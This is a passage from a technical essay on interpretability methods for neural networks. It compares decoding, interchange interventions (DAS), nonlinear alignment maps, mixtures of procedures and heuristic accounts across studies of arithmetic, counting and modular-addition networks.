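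Wu and colleagues used a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. They ran it at seven layers and at each word or word fragment from the price onwards, with three random starts, and reported the best. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

| Procedure | Approximate baseline | Best IIA | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
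| Left and Right Boundary | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

The boundary procedures have an IIA equal to or above the model's own accuracy of 0.85. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy when a swap happens to correct a mistake. The difference between the procedures is larger than the raw scores suggest, because the lower-scoring procedures start from a higher baseline.

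The losing procedures can beat their baselines without describing what the model does, because there are only two possible answers and many swaps leave the predicted answer unchanged. Suppose the base input has a price of $3.00 and a range from $2.00 to $7.00, and the source input has a price of $8.00 and a range from $1.00 to $6.00. Swapping the mid-point, the range, or the check on the lower bound leaves the predicted answer at yes. A swap that had no effect on the model would therefore count as a success for all three procedures.

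A learned rotation can improve on this by pushing the model towards the more common answer. Wu and colleagues report that always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. When they ran the same search on a model of the same size with random weights, which could not do the task, IIA reached 69% at some positions. The losing procedures' best scores are barely higher than that. The small difference may come from overlap between the procedures. Raising the lower bound also raises the mid-point, so a swap that carries information about the bound often moves the answer in the direction the mid-point procedure predicts.

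Wu and colleagues also tested whether the rotations worked under other conditions. A rotation trained on one price range scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on another. Rotations for "Left and Right Boundary" scored 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text before the question, and the same when they changed the answers from yes and no to true and false. In the random model, IIA fell to 0 on all these tests, so the boundary procedures' success is unlikely to be due to accidental structure.

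The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two winning procedures, "Left Boundary" and "Left and Right Boundary". The distinction isn't necessary, because a model can fit both descriptions: "Left Boundary" just leaves out one of the variables in the other.

### Two ways to count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared rival programs that are harder to tell apart. Their networks read 1 to 20 demonstration symbols and a trigger symbol, then had to produce the same number of response symbols as demonstration symbols and stop. The "Up-Down" program keeps one count, which rises with each demonstration symbol and falls with each response. The "Up-Up" program counts demonstration and response symbols separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Both programs also record whether the trigger has appeared.

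Suppose the network has read six demonstration symbols and produced two responses in the base, so it should produce four more. In the source, it has read ten and produced four. Swapping the single count of the Up-Down program should make the network produce six more responses. For the Up-Up program, swapping the demonstration count should make it produce eight more, and swapping the response count should make it produce two more.

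Grant and colleagues first used rotations, as in standard DAS. In recurrent networks that saw different symbols in the two phases, the Up-Down variables had higher IIA than the Up-Up variables. But GRUs that saw the same symbol in both phases had fairly low IIA for both programs. When plotted, their hidden states moved along a line during the demonstration, jumped back, and then moved in the same direction during the response, at a rate that depended on the number of symbols. Grant and colleagues wrote another program to capture this pattern, but its IIA was only 58.1%.

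They then allowed a wider class of linear maps. A rotation assigns perpendicular directions to different variables, so swapping one variable leaves the others alone. A general linear map can use directions that overlap. With these maps, both programs scored above 95% in the same GRUs. Grant and colleagues suggest that this may be because the single count is the difference between the two separate counts:

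count = demonstration count - response count

The bracketed sums raise the same problem because the running total is the difference between two separate totals. An intervention can transfer that difference without showing whether the network computes one total or two. Another program reached only 72.2% in one kind of GRU and 89.4% in the other, so the linear maps did not fit every program equally well. Still, Grant and colleagues conclude that success with a linear map is less informative about which program a network has learned, and they do not claim that these GRUs have a distinct count the way the other recurrent networks do.

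Two of their other results support the case for interventions. In a recurrent network with 20 units, two units visibly tracked the count. When the researchers swapped the values of both, the network behaved as the Up-Down program predicts in only 39.9% of trials, and the remaining trials showed no consistent pattern.

They also trained two-layer transformers on the task and replaced the most recent hidden state after the first layer with one from another sequence. In 96.4% of trials, the transformers behaved as they would have without the replacement. These transformers recompute the information they need from the earlier symbols at each step, so they do not pass a count forward as a recurrent network does. Even if a decoder could read the current count from such a state, the network would not be using that state as a running record.

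### Swaps that work through an unused pathway

A successful swap can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that simply copies its input x. It has three hidden units and computes:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the input x to the output. The first unit also holds x, but nothing downstream uses it. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always 0.

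Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and we swap only the part of the state that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5). They differ by 4 in the first unit, and the swap splits this difference equally between the first and second units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had transferred the input. The information came from the first unit, which the network ignores, and reached the output through the second, which is normally 0.

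Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research had suggested that the model uses a signal about which name comes first, and had found no significant role for the small network inside layer 8 in passing on that signal. They used DAS to look for a single direction carrying the signal, both inside that small network and in the model's main hidden state after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means no preference on average and more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name.

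| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All activations inside the small network | -8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction inside the small network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the main hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

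The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the small network's output. It can lie in at least 2,304 dimensions, because the weights that follow turn 3,072 numbers into 768. Swapping one learned direction inside the small network had a larger effect than swapping everything in it, but removing the disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The direction in the main hidden state lost much less of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues treat it as a faithful representation of the signal.

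In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers behind the Alpaca study reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions are facts about how networks represent information. They also apply the test to the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the right place to intervene. Swapping that unit gives 5, but swapping only the part that can affect the output gives 1.8. By this test, the right direction would also count as an illusion.

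The figure of 1.8 depends on how the researcher carries out the swap. Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector shorter than 1, which was used here without rescaling. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it, so in the copying network the test doesn't distinguish the misleading direction with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between the directions is artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange their roles.

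The GPT-2 results are therefore more important. Wu and colleagues found almost the same pattern when they ran DAS, with an IIA of about 70% in the main hidden state and 4% inside the small network. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference, because several components can contribute to one signal. Three components with an effect of nearly 50% each would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues object that this measure can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured preference falls by about 50%, but the model's answer stays the same.

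They also criticise an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction might only make the model return the source's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts.

A search can exploit unused pathways for any hypothesis, so a high score for one procedure is weak evidence until researchers have run the same search for its rivals. If one procedure then scores 0.90 and a rival scores 0.70, unused pathways explain the difference only if they are easier to exploit for the higher-scoring procedure. Researchers can check for this by testing the learned direction on new kinds of input and by comparing its effect with that of swapping the whole component.

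### Maps that can fit any procedure

Allowing only rotations or linear maps limits what a search can do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, the test can't tell which algorithm a network uses. They allow any reversible map from a hidden state to new coordinates, and make the swap in those coordinates. Under their assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some such map gives a perfect match.

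The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite strings of text are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network also needs enough units to arrange the algorithm's variables in order, and it must solve the task.

The bracketed sums show why this is possible. If the hidden state identifies everything the network has read so far, an unrestricted map can compute any variable from it, including the variables of both strategies. After the earlier swap, the cumulative strategy predicts 8. The map could produce that answer by turning the altered coordinates into the hidden state that the network would have after reading "(10 - ((2 - 7", where the running total is 15 and the operators match the base. The network would then finish the sum (10 - ((2 - 7) + 7)) and answer 8. For the recursive strategy,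 the map could use the state after "(5 - ((9 - 2", and the network would answer -9. Both strategies would appear to succeed in any network that evaluates these sums correctly, because the map does the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. A decoder powerful enough to evaluate the expression itself has the same problem.

Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They trained a small network to decide, given two pairs of inputs, whether both pairs contain equal inputs or neither does. With linear maps, IIA for the procedures that first compare the inputs within a pair was much lower in the third layer than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network held the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most powerful maps also reached more than 80% IIA in a network with random weights.

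They then used the two-name task on the Pythia language models. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA in models with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, which only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Linear maps came close to that only in the fully trained model.

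Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists, but they note that it may rely on complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, which they describe as an extreme form of overfitting. A map learned from limited data might not work on new inputs. In their experiments, one procedure stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small to extract its variable. But they measured IIA on held-out data, so memorising training examples can't explain the high scores in random networks.

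Choosing how powerful a map to use between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables has been called a dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, while a more powerful map may fit procedures that the network does not run. There is no accepted principle for how much power to allow, and the same question remains unsettled for decoders. Unlike decoding, interventions require the network's output to change, but they still need an assumption about how the network encodes its variables.

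Even restricted maps can support more than one explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can align with the same network. In the GRUs, for example, both counting programs scored above 95% under linear maps. Wu and colleagues don't consider multiple explanations a problem in themselves. They note that a network computing x - x + x copies its input in two ways, and that a description of either copy is accurate.

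That reply works when the descriptions are compatible, such as one boundary check and two, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether a network keeps one running total or two separate ones. A high IIA for one procedure is weak evidence until the researcher has tested the rival with the same class of map, the same number of swapped coordinates and the same amount of training. If both score highly, the interventions haven't shown which procedure the network uses.

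### Choosing interventions on which the hypotheses disagree

Random swaps waste effort when the hypotheses predict the same answer for most swaps. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that runs only informative interventions. The researcher starts with candidate procedures that all fit the ordinary data. At each step, the researcher finds an intervention on which at least two remaining candidates disagree, runs it on the network, and discards every candidate the result contradicts. For the bracketed sums, the researcher would never swap the whole hidden state, because both strategies predict 22 for that swap.

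The researcher measures how far each intervention departs from the original input or state, and sets a maximum. The process stops when the remaining candidates all predict the same result for every intervention within that limit, though several different procedures may remain. The researcher can check this condition without knowing the true procedure. If the true procedure was among the original candidates, it must still be among those remaining, because no correct result could have ruled it out. Since the others agree with it, every remaining candidate then correctly predicts the network's behaviour on all permitted interventions, including the ones nobody ran.

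Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on networks that read images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, the network must use the left of the other two digits; otherwise, it must use the right. The answer is 1 if the chosen digit is 5 or more. In the ordinary images, large digits are close to red and small ones are close to green, so a network can succeed by reading either shape or colour. Standard image networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But after the researchers edited a single digit, the networks gave the wrong answer for its shape 26% of the time.

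The interventions edited the image by either recolouring a digit or replacing it with one of the other size. Recolouring carried a penalty equal to the size of the change on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacement carried a penalty of 1. Because the networks' outputs were continuous, the researchers counted two predictions as equal if they were within 0.05 of each other. With a maximum penalty of 0.5 per intervention, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, with a total penalty of 4.0. The average number of edits ranged from 7.6 for the networks trained on perfectly matched colours to 21.1 for those that saw the most mismatched colours. Choosing at random among the edits that separated the candidates raised the total penalty to 5.3, and choosing at random among all edits raised it to 33.9.

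The true procedure was among the candidates for 96% of the images. In all 1,728 runs on those images, across several settings, the surviving candidates correctly predicted the network's output on every permitted intervention, which the researchers confirmed by trying every one. For the other images, 12% of the guarantees were wrong.

The method failed in a more worrying way on three networks that the researchers built to match none of the listed procedures. In every candidate procedure, an internal unit that represents the pointer digit selects which of the other digits the network uses. In these three networks, a separate component made that selection from the pointer's colour, so changing the unit had no effect. The method did not detect this because it only tests points on which the candidates differ, and they all give the unit the same role. When the researchers allowed the method to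 change the unit directly, with a maximum cost of 1, 97% of the runs ended with a false guarantee.

Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend adding random interventions after the method stops. Twenty of them exposed 69% of the false guarantees. If the surviving candidates are wrong about a share ρ of the permitted interventions, the number of random checks needed to catch an error with probability 1 - β is about:

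n = ln(1/β) / ρ

A researcher would need about 60 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a candidate that is wrong on 5% of interventions. Such checks also make sense for the bracketed sums. If the recursive and cumulative strategies are the only candidates, the method stops at the cumulative strategy once an intervention rules out the recursive one, even if the network actually keeps two totals.

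With the image networks, researchers also don't have to search for the right part of the state, because each digit has its own unit. Khanzadeh and colleagues note that when a variable is spread across many units, a researcher would first have to learn a map from those units to the variable. The choice of map would then affect which procedures are ruled out.

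## The case that a network may run no single algorithm

On a third view, the question of whether a network runs the recursive or the cumulative strategy may have no correct answer. Training only adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the network's output. It doesn't require the network to carry out either procedure exactly, or to treat every input in the same way. Researchers who use decoding comparisons or interventions can assume that the network runs one of the two, because they score each hypothesis and pick the one with the higher score.

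On the third view, a network might not match any neat procedure, however many researchers list. This is a stronger claim than that their list may be missing one. A network that keeps separate totals of the numbers to add and the numbers to subtract still follows an exact procedure, which a researcher could add to the list.

### Four departures from a single procedure

The bracketed sums illustrate four ways in which a network can depart from a single exact procedure:

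- It can run a noisy version of one procedure. It might hold 5.6 or 6.3 where the cumulative strategy has a running total of 6.
- It can compute only some of a procedure's variables. In (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)), it might evaluate (2 - 3) as a unit, as the recursive strategy does, but combine the result with the 5 straight away and never compute the value of ((2 - 3) + 7).
- It can use different procedures on different inputs. It might run the recursive strategy on shallow expressions, where there is little to store, and the cumulative strategy on deeply nested ones.
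- It can blend procedures on every input. It might work out the answer in both ways and average them, or hold a number that lies between the two strategies' results.

A network may implement one strategy partially, in a noisy or incomplete form, or it may mix strategies by switching between them or blending them. A real network could combine several of these. The differences matter because the cumulative strategy is still the best description of a noisy cumulative network, but it is wrong on some inputs for a network that switches. A decoding gap in favour of the cumulative target could appear in any of the four cases.

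A single procedure can also look like a mixture of algorithms. The parity-associative transformers find the parity of a permutation in one way and the rest of the state in another, but they do both on every input.

### Smooth trajectories in the arithmetic network

Hupkes and colleagues' decoders gave the first sign of approximation in the arithmetic network. The decoders' predictions changed smoothly at points where the cumulative target jumps, such as the 7 in the example expression, where the target drops from 6 to -1.

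A linear decoder reads each hidden state separately, so if its prediction drifts over several steps, the drift must come from the hidden states, though possibly from a part the network doesn't use. Noise in the states can't fully explain such a drift. It makes a fitted decoder's predictions less extreme, which shrinks jumps in the predictions but doesn't spread them over later steps.

Two hypothetical networks show why smoothness alone doesn't identify the departure. The first runs the cumulative strategy with a lag, so at each symbol its total moves 80% of the way from its previous value to the correct one. The second holds the sum of 80% of the cumulative result and 20% of the recursive result.

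| Step | Symbol | Cumulative result | Recursive result | Lagging network | Blended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | - | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | ( | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | + | 6 | -1 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 11 | 7 | -1 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 12 | ) | -1 | -1 | -0.7 | -1.0 |
| 13 | ) | -1 | -1 | -0.9 | -1.0 |

At the 7, both networks hold 0.4, so both seem to make only part of the jump. They differ at the opening bracket in step 4, where the cumulative result stays at 5 but the recursive result resets to 0, which lowers the blend. A researcher looking for a blend should therefore examine the steps where only one target changes.

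The decoders' weaker results on right-branching expressions are similarly ambiguous. These expressions keep more brackets open at once, so errors in the stored modes could build up. But the network could also be blending the two strategies. Both give the same result at every step of a fully left-branching expression, so a blend would lower decoding accuracy only on other expressions.

### What a second correlation can reveal

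A small calculation shows how the decoder for the losing target can help. Let A and B be two targets, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Suppose the state is a single number that equals A on a random 70% of inputs and B on the other 30%. Its correlations with the two targets are:

r(state, A) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

r(state, B) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65

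Now suppose that another network's state is always A plus just enough random noise to lower its correlation with A to 0.85. This state is related to B only through A, so its correlation with B is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. The decoder for A is equally accurate in both networks, and in both it is more accurate than the decoder for B. The mixture can be identified only by its correlation with B, which is 0.225 higher.

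| What the state holds | r with A | r with B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plus unrelated noise | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| A on 70% of inputs, B on the other 30% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 × A + 0.3 × B, plus unrelated noise | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The last row is a blend with a noise variance of 0.21. It has the same correlations as the switching network, so the two scores can't distinguish switching from blending, but the individual errors can. The switching network matches A exactly on 70% of inputs and misses by the full difference between A and B on the rest, while the blended network has errors of varying size on nearly all inputs.

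The calculation assumes that the choice between A and B is unrelated to their values and to how closely they agree. A network that switched according to nesting would probably break this assumption, because the correlation between the recursive and cumulative results depends on how the brackets nest. The calculation also assumes that the noise is unrelated to B. If B and the errors in a copy of A both tracked the last number read, the correlation with B would rise without any second procedure.

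The least realistic assumption is that the state is a single number. A hidden state of 15 numbers could also contain an unused copy of B, which the decoder for B would find. An excess in B therefore shows that the state contains information about B beyond what A supplies. A researcher has to intervene or split up the inputs to find out whether the network uses that information, and on which inputs.

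### Assigning inputs to different procedures

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The model learned to do this perfectly. They considered seven simple procedures, each with one intermediate variable, which was one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the full sum. In each layer, they used distributed alignment search to look for each variable and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

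Up to layer 4, the researchers could swap X, Y and Z separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could find only the full sum. The change between those layers was gradual, and the partial sums fitted only some of the swaps. X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, which they attribute to GPT-2 having access to X but not Z when it processes Y.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the model represents different quantities for different inputs. The intermediate scores alone don't establish this, since a noisy partial sum or a blend could also make some swaps fail. But one can test the hypothesis in more detail by assigning each input to the procedure that describes it best.

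The method first tests each procedure on every pair of inputs, swapping in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps work, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The researcher sets a minimum IIA, such as 0.95. For each procedure, a greedy search starts with the inputs that do best overall and adds others as long as the group's average score stays above the minimum. The procedure with the largest group keeps its inputs, and the search repeats on the rest. Any inputs left at the end go to a trivial procedure whose only variable is the full sum. That procedure is always accurate, because swapping the full sum just swaps the answer, but it doesn't explain how the model reached the answer.

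The share of inputs explained by the other procedures is what they call the strength of the hypothesis:

strength = 1 - (inputs assigned to the trivial procedure / all inputs)

Strength trades off against accuracy. Assigning all 1,000 sums to the trivial procedure gives an IIA of 100% and a strength of 0. Assigning them all to X + Y gives a strength of 1, but many swaps fail in the middle layers. A researcher can vary the minimum IIA to see how much of the input space a hypothesis explains at each level of accuracy.

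At layer 7, combinations of procedures explained more of the sums than their members did alone when the minimum IIA was between 0.9 and 1. At 0.8, this advantage disappeared. The researchers also examined layer 10 on a second task, which used logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)" and had 64 possible inputs. With a minimum IIA of 1, single procedures explained at most 50% of the inputs. Combining a procedure that stores X with one that stores X after applying any "not" directly in front of it explained 75%. Another combination explained 88%, although each of its members explained less than half. With a minimum of 0.8, every procedure explained all the inputs, alone or combined.

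### The objection that a mixture can fit anything

A critic can reply that a flexible enough mixture of procedures would fit any network. If some inputs don't fit the first procedure, the researcher can assign them to a second, and assign any that still don't fit to a third.

The strength measure partly addresses this. A researcher can always keep accuracy high by moving difficult inputs to the trivial procedure, but each move lowers the strength. Large groups are also unlikely to arise by chance. When the minimum IIA is 1, a group of 32 inputs must pass all 32 × 31 = 992 swaps.

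The measure doesn't penalize adding a second procedure, though. The search first takes the largest group that any one procedure can explain and then adds to it, so a combination always does at least as well as its best member. The gain can be large even if there is nothing to discover. Suppose two procedures each fail on one pair of inputs in 20, at random. By a rough calculation, a greedy search through 64 inputs would find a perfect group of about 28 for the first procedure and another 20 or so for the second. That would raise the strength from about 44% to about 75%, much like the first result for the logical expressions. Real failures may well have a pattern, but the increase in strength doesn't show that they do.

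A better test is whether the grouping works for new inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) added this step in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They looked for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs pass the swaps in both directions. They then trained a classifier to predict from an input's features whether it belongs to the group, and used it to sort inputs that were not used in the search.

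In one experiment, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through the statement's position in the list. This held for only 24% of input pairs overall, and mainly when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last. On new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, the hypothesis reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%. With a classifier that used features of the model's internal activity, it reached 98%. An arbitrary grouping of inputs would not have carried over to new ones like this. The result supports a change of mechanism between the ends and the middle of the list, though it doesn't identify what the model does in the middle.

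Another experiment shows how a single procedure can produce an intermediate score. Li, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r each stood for a comparison between two symbols. A network could reach the same answers by computing "(p or r) and (q or r)", so the task has rival hypotheses. The researchers first tested a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, and it had an IIA of about 0.78 at one early location. When they grouped the inputs, they found that the hypothesis worked mainly where "p and q" was false. On those inputs, the final answer is the same as r, and the location held r. By repeating the analysis, they recovered "(p and q) or r" as the model's procedure. The intermediate score came from a wrongly chosen variable, not from the model switching between procedures.

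Splitting the inputs can also make a test too easy. In a third experiment, the researchers tried to find where Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. But swapping the language between two cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap with no effect would also pass. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the location separates a few large language groups but does not represent language in general.

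### Many heuristics on one prompt

The earlier calculation blended two methods, but a network might blend hundreds. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Patching one component at a time showed that a few attention heads in Llama3-8B bring information about the numbers and the operator to the final position. The small feed-forward networks in the second half of the model then raise the score of the correct answer.

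About 200 units in each of these feed-forward networks, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to at least one such pattern and call the collection a "bag of heuristics". The model answers 158 if enough heuristics raise that number's score, and no single heuristic determines the answer.

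They tested this account by disabling units. When they disabled all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. Disabling units from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 units per layer from heuristics that applied to the prompt brought accuracy close to zero, even in versions of the model saved early in training.

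The prompts the model got wrong had more matching units than the ones it got right, which is evidence against the idea that it failed because too few heuristics applied. But in total, the matching units raised the correct answer's score slightly less on the prompts it got wrong, which suggests that the heuristics applied too weakly or unreliably.

A bag of heuristics is arguably still an algorithm, one that finds every rule that applies, adds up the scores and chooses the highest. But researchers usually have a different sort of algorithm in mind when they compare two methods taught in school. A decoder might recover an intermediate value from one of those methods because the heuristics happen to narrow it down, and the gap in decoding accuracy would then reflect the patterns the heuristics cover. Nikankin and colleagues also defined the types of heuristic themselves, and the models they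 studied treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol. They warn that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Clocks, pizzas and the level of description

Small networks trained to add numbers on a cycle give a cleaner example of several computations running side by side. On a cycle of 12, as on a clock face, 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a cycle of 59 and found two algorithms. Both place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k.

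The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

average = cos(w(a - b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The line from the centre through this point depends only on a + b, so the network can find the answer from the "slice" that contains the point. But the distance from the centre depends on a - b. If the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The algorithms therefore give each possible answer c a different score:

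Clock: cos(w(a + b - c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a - b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b - c))

In a network whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores from each main circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention behaved like the Clock.

A single Pizza circle makes systematic errors on pairs of numbers that lie on opposite sides of it. The network used several circles with different values of k, which compensates for these errors because each circle places different pairs opposite each other. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. The network was thus combining several imperfect copies of one algorithm on every input.

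Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Most networks with circular arrangements behaved like either the Clock or the Pizza, but the transition between them suggested that some networks might use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Many networks didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers did, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves. These networks may run neither the Clock nor the Pizza, and the researchers left their algorithms for future work.

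Even if a network does run one of the candidate algorithms, it could be hard to tell which one from decoding accuracy. Suppose a researcher trains a decoder to predict the Clock's variable, cos(w(a + b)), from a network that runs the Pizza with a single circle. After its nonlinear step, that network holds approximately cos(w(a + b)) multiplied by |cos(w(a - b)/2)|. The correlation between this product and cos(w(a + b)) is (2/π)/√(1/2), or about 0.90. The decoder would therefore do well even though the network never adds the angles exactly.

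In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the network combines several such sets until the correct answer stands out. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. As their theory predicts, the number of different circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the cycle's length.

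If McCracken and colleagues are right, networks that run different algorithms under one description run the same algorithm under another. Networks that compute the bracketed sums can also be described in more than one way. A network that keeps one running total and a network that keeps two both use the mode to give each number its sign as it arrives. They share an algorithm if we describe only how they handle the signs, but not if we also describe how they store the totals. Likewise, a network that switched between one total and two would run a single algorithm only under the less detailed description.

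## When the rival variables are correlated

A decoder trained to predict procedure B's values can use anything in the hidden state, so it can beat guessing even if the network runs only procedure A. If B tends to be high when A is high, the decoder can read A and use it as an estimate of B. The decoding gap therefore depends on how closely the two targets are related, as well as on what the network computes.

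### Reading B through A

Rescale both targets to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then split B into the part that A predicts and a remainder, e:

B = r(A, B) × A + e

Suppose e is uncorrelated with every number in the hidden state, so that the state carries linear information about B only through A. Each number's covariance with B is then r(A, B) times its covariance with A. The best linear decoder for B has the same weights as the best one for A, all multiplied by r(A, B), and its accuracy is:

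r(state, B) = r(A, B) × r(state, A)

The earlier mixture calculation used this rule to get from 0.85 to 0.425. A negative correlation between the targets helps the decoder as much as a positive one of the same size, because the decoder can reverse the sign of its weights.

In the arithmetic experiment, r was 0.95 for the cumulative target and 0.52 for the recursive one, a ratio of about 0.55. If the two targets had a correlation of 0.55 on the test expressions, a network that held only a slightly noisy running total would produce both scores without any recursive computation. Hupkes and colleagues do not report the correlation between the targets, and neither does the chapter on this experiment in Hupkes's thesis.

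### Estimating the missing correlation

We can estimate the correlation from the two procedures. The recursive result and the running total are equal except inside a bracket that follows an operator, where the recursive strategy sets the earlier numbers aside and restarts from 0. Inside such a bracket, whether a number is added to or subtracted from the running total depends partly on operators outside the bracket. If plus and minus are equally common and the numbers average 0, the positive and negative cases cancel out, so only the steps where the two results must be equal contribute to the correlation.

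The variance of each result is proportional to how many numbers it includes, which gives:

r(A, B) = S / √(C × R)

Here C is the count of numbers included in the cumulative result, summed over all steps, and R is the same sum for the recursive result. S sums the count over only the steps at which the two results must be equal. For an expression of the form (a ± (b ± c)), the cumulative counts are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and the recursive counts are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3. The results are equal at the first three steps and the last two, so C is 16, R is 12, S is 8, and the correlation is about 0.58.

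For nine numbers, the correlation depends on how the researcher samples the brackets. If each bracket is equally likely to divide its numbers at any point, the averages are 153 for C, 75 for R and 41 for S, and the correlation is about 0.38. If every possible bracketing is equally likely, the correlation is about 0.36. A network that keeps only a running total, decoded at 0.95, should then give an r of about 0.35 for the recursive target, well below the reported 0.52.

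The difference could arise without recursive computation, because the state probably contains more than the running total. A network has to register each number as it arrives, and the recursive result equals that number when the number directly follows an opening bracket. The next table gives the highest r a linear decoder could reach from each of several hypothetical states, under the first way of sampling brackets.

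| What the state holds | r with cumulative target | r with recursive target |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | 1 | 0.38 |
| Running total and the last number read | 1 | 0.42 |
| Running total and any number directly after an opening bracket, kept until after its operator | 1 | 0.50 |
| Current recursive result | 0.38 | 1 |
| Current recursive result and the outermost unfinished result | 0.80 | 1 |

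A running total and a short memory for recent symbols would thus account for nearly all of the 0.52. The mode could raise it further if a unit's activity combined it with the running total, because the running total and the recursive result tend to move in opposite directions inside a bracket that is being subtracted. The mode alone gives a linear decoder no information about the recursive result, because positive and negative numbers are equally common.

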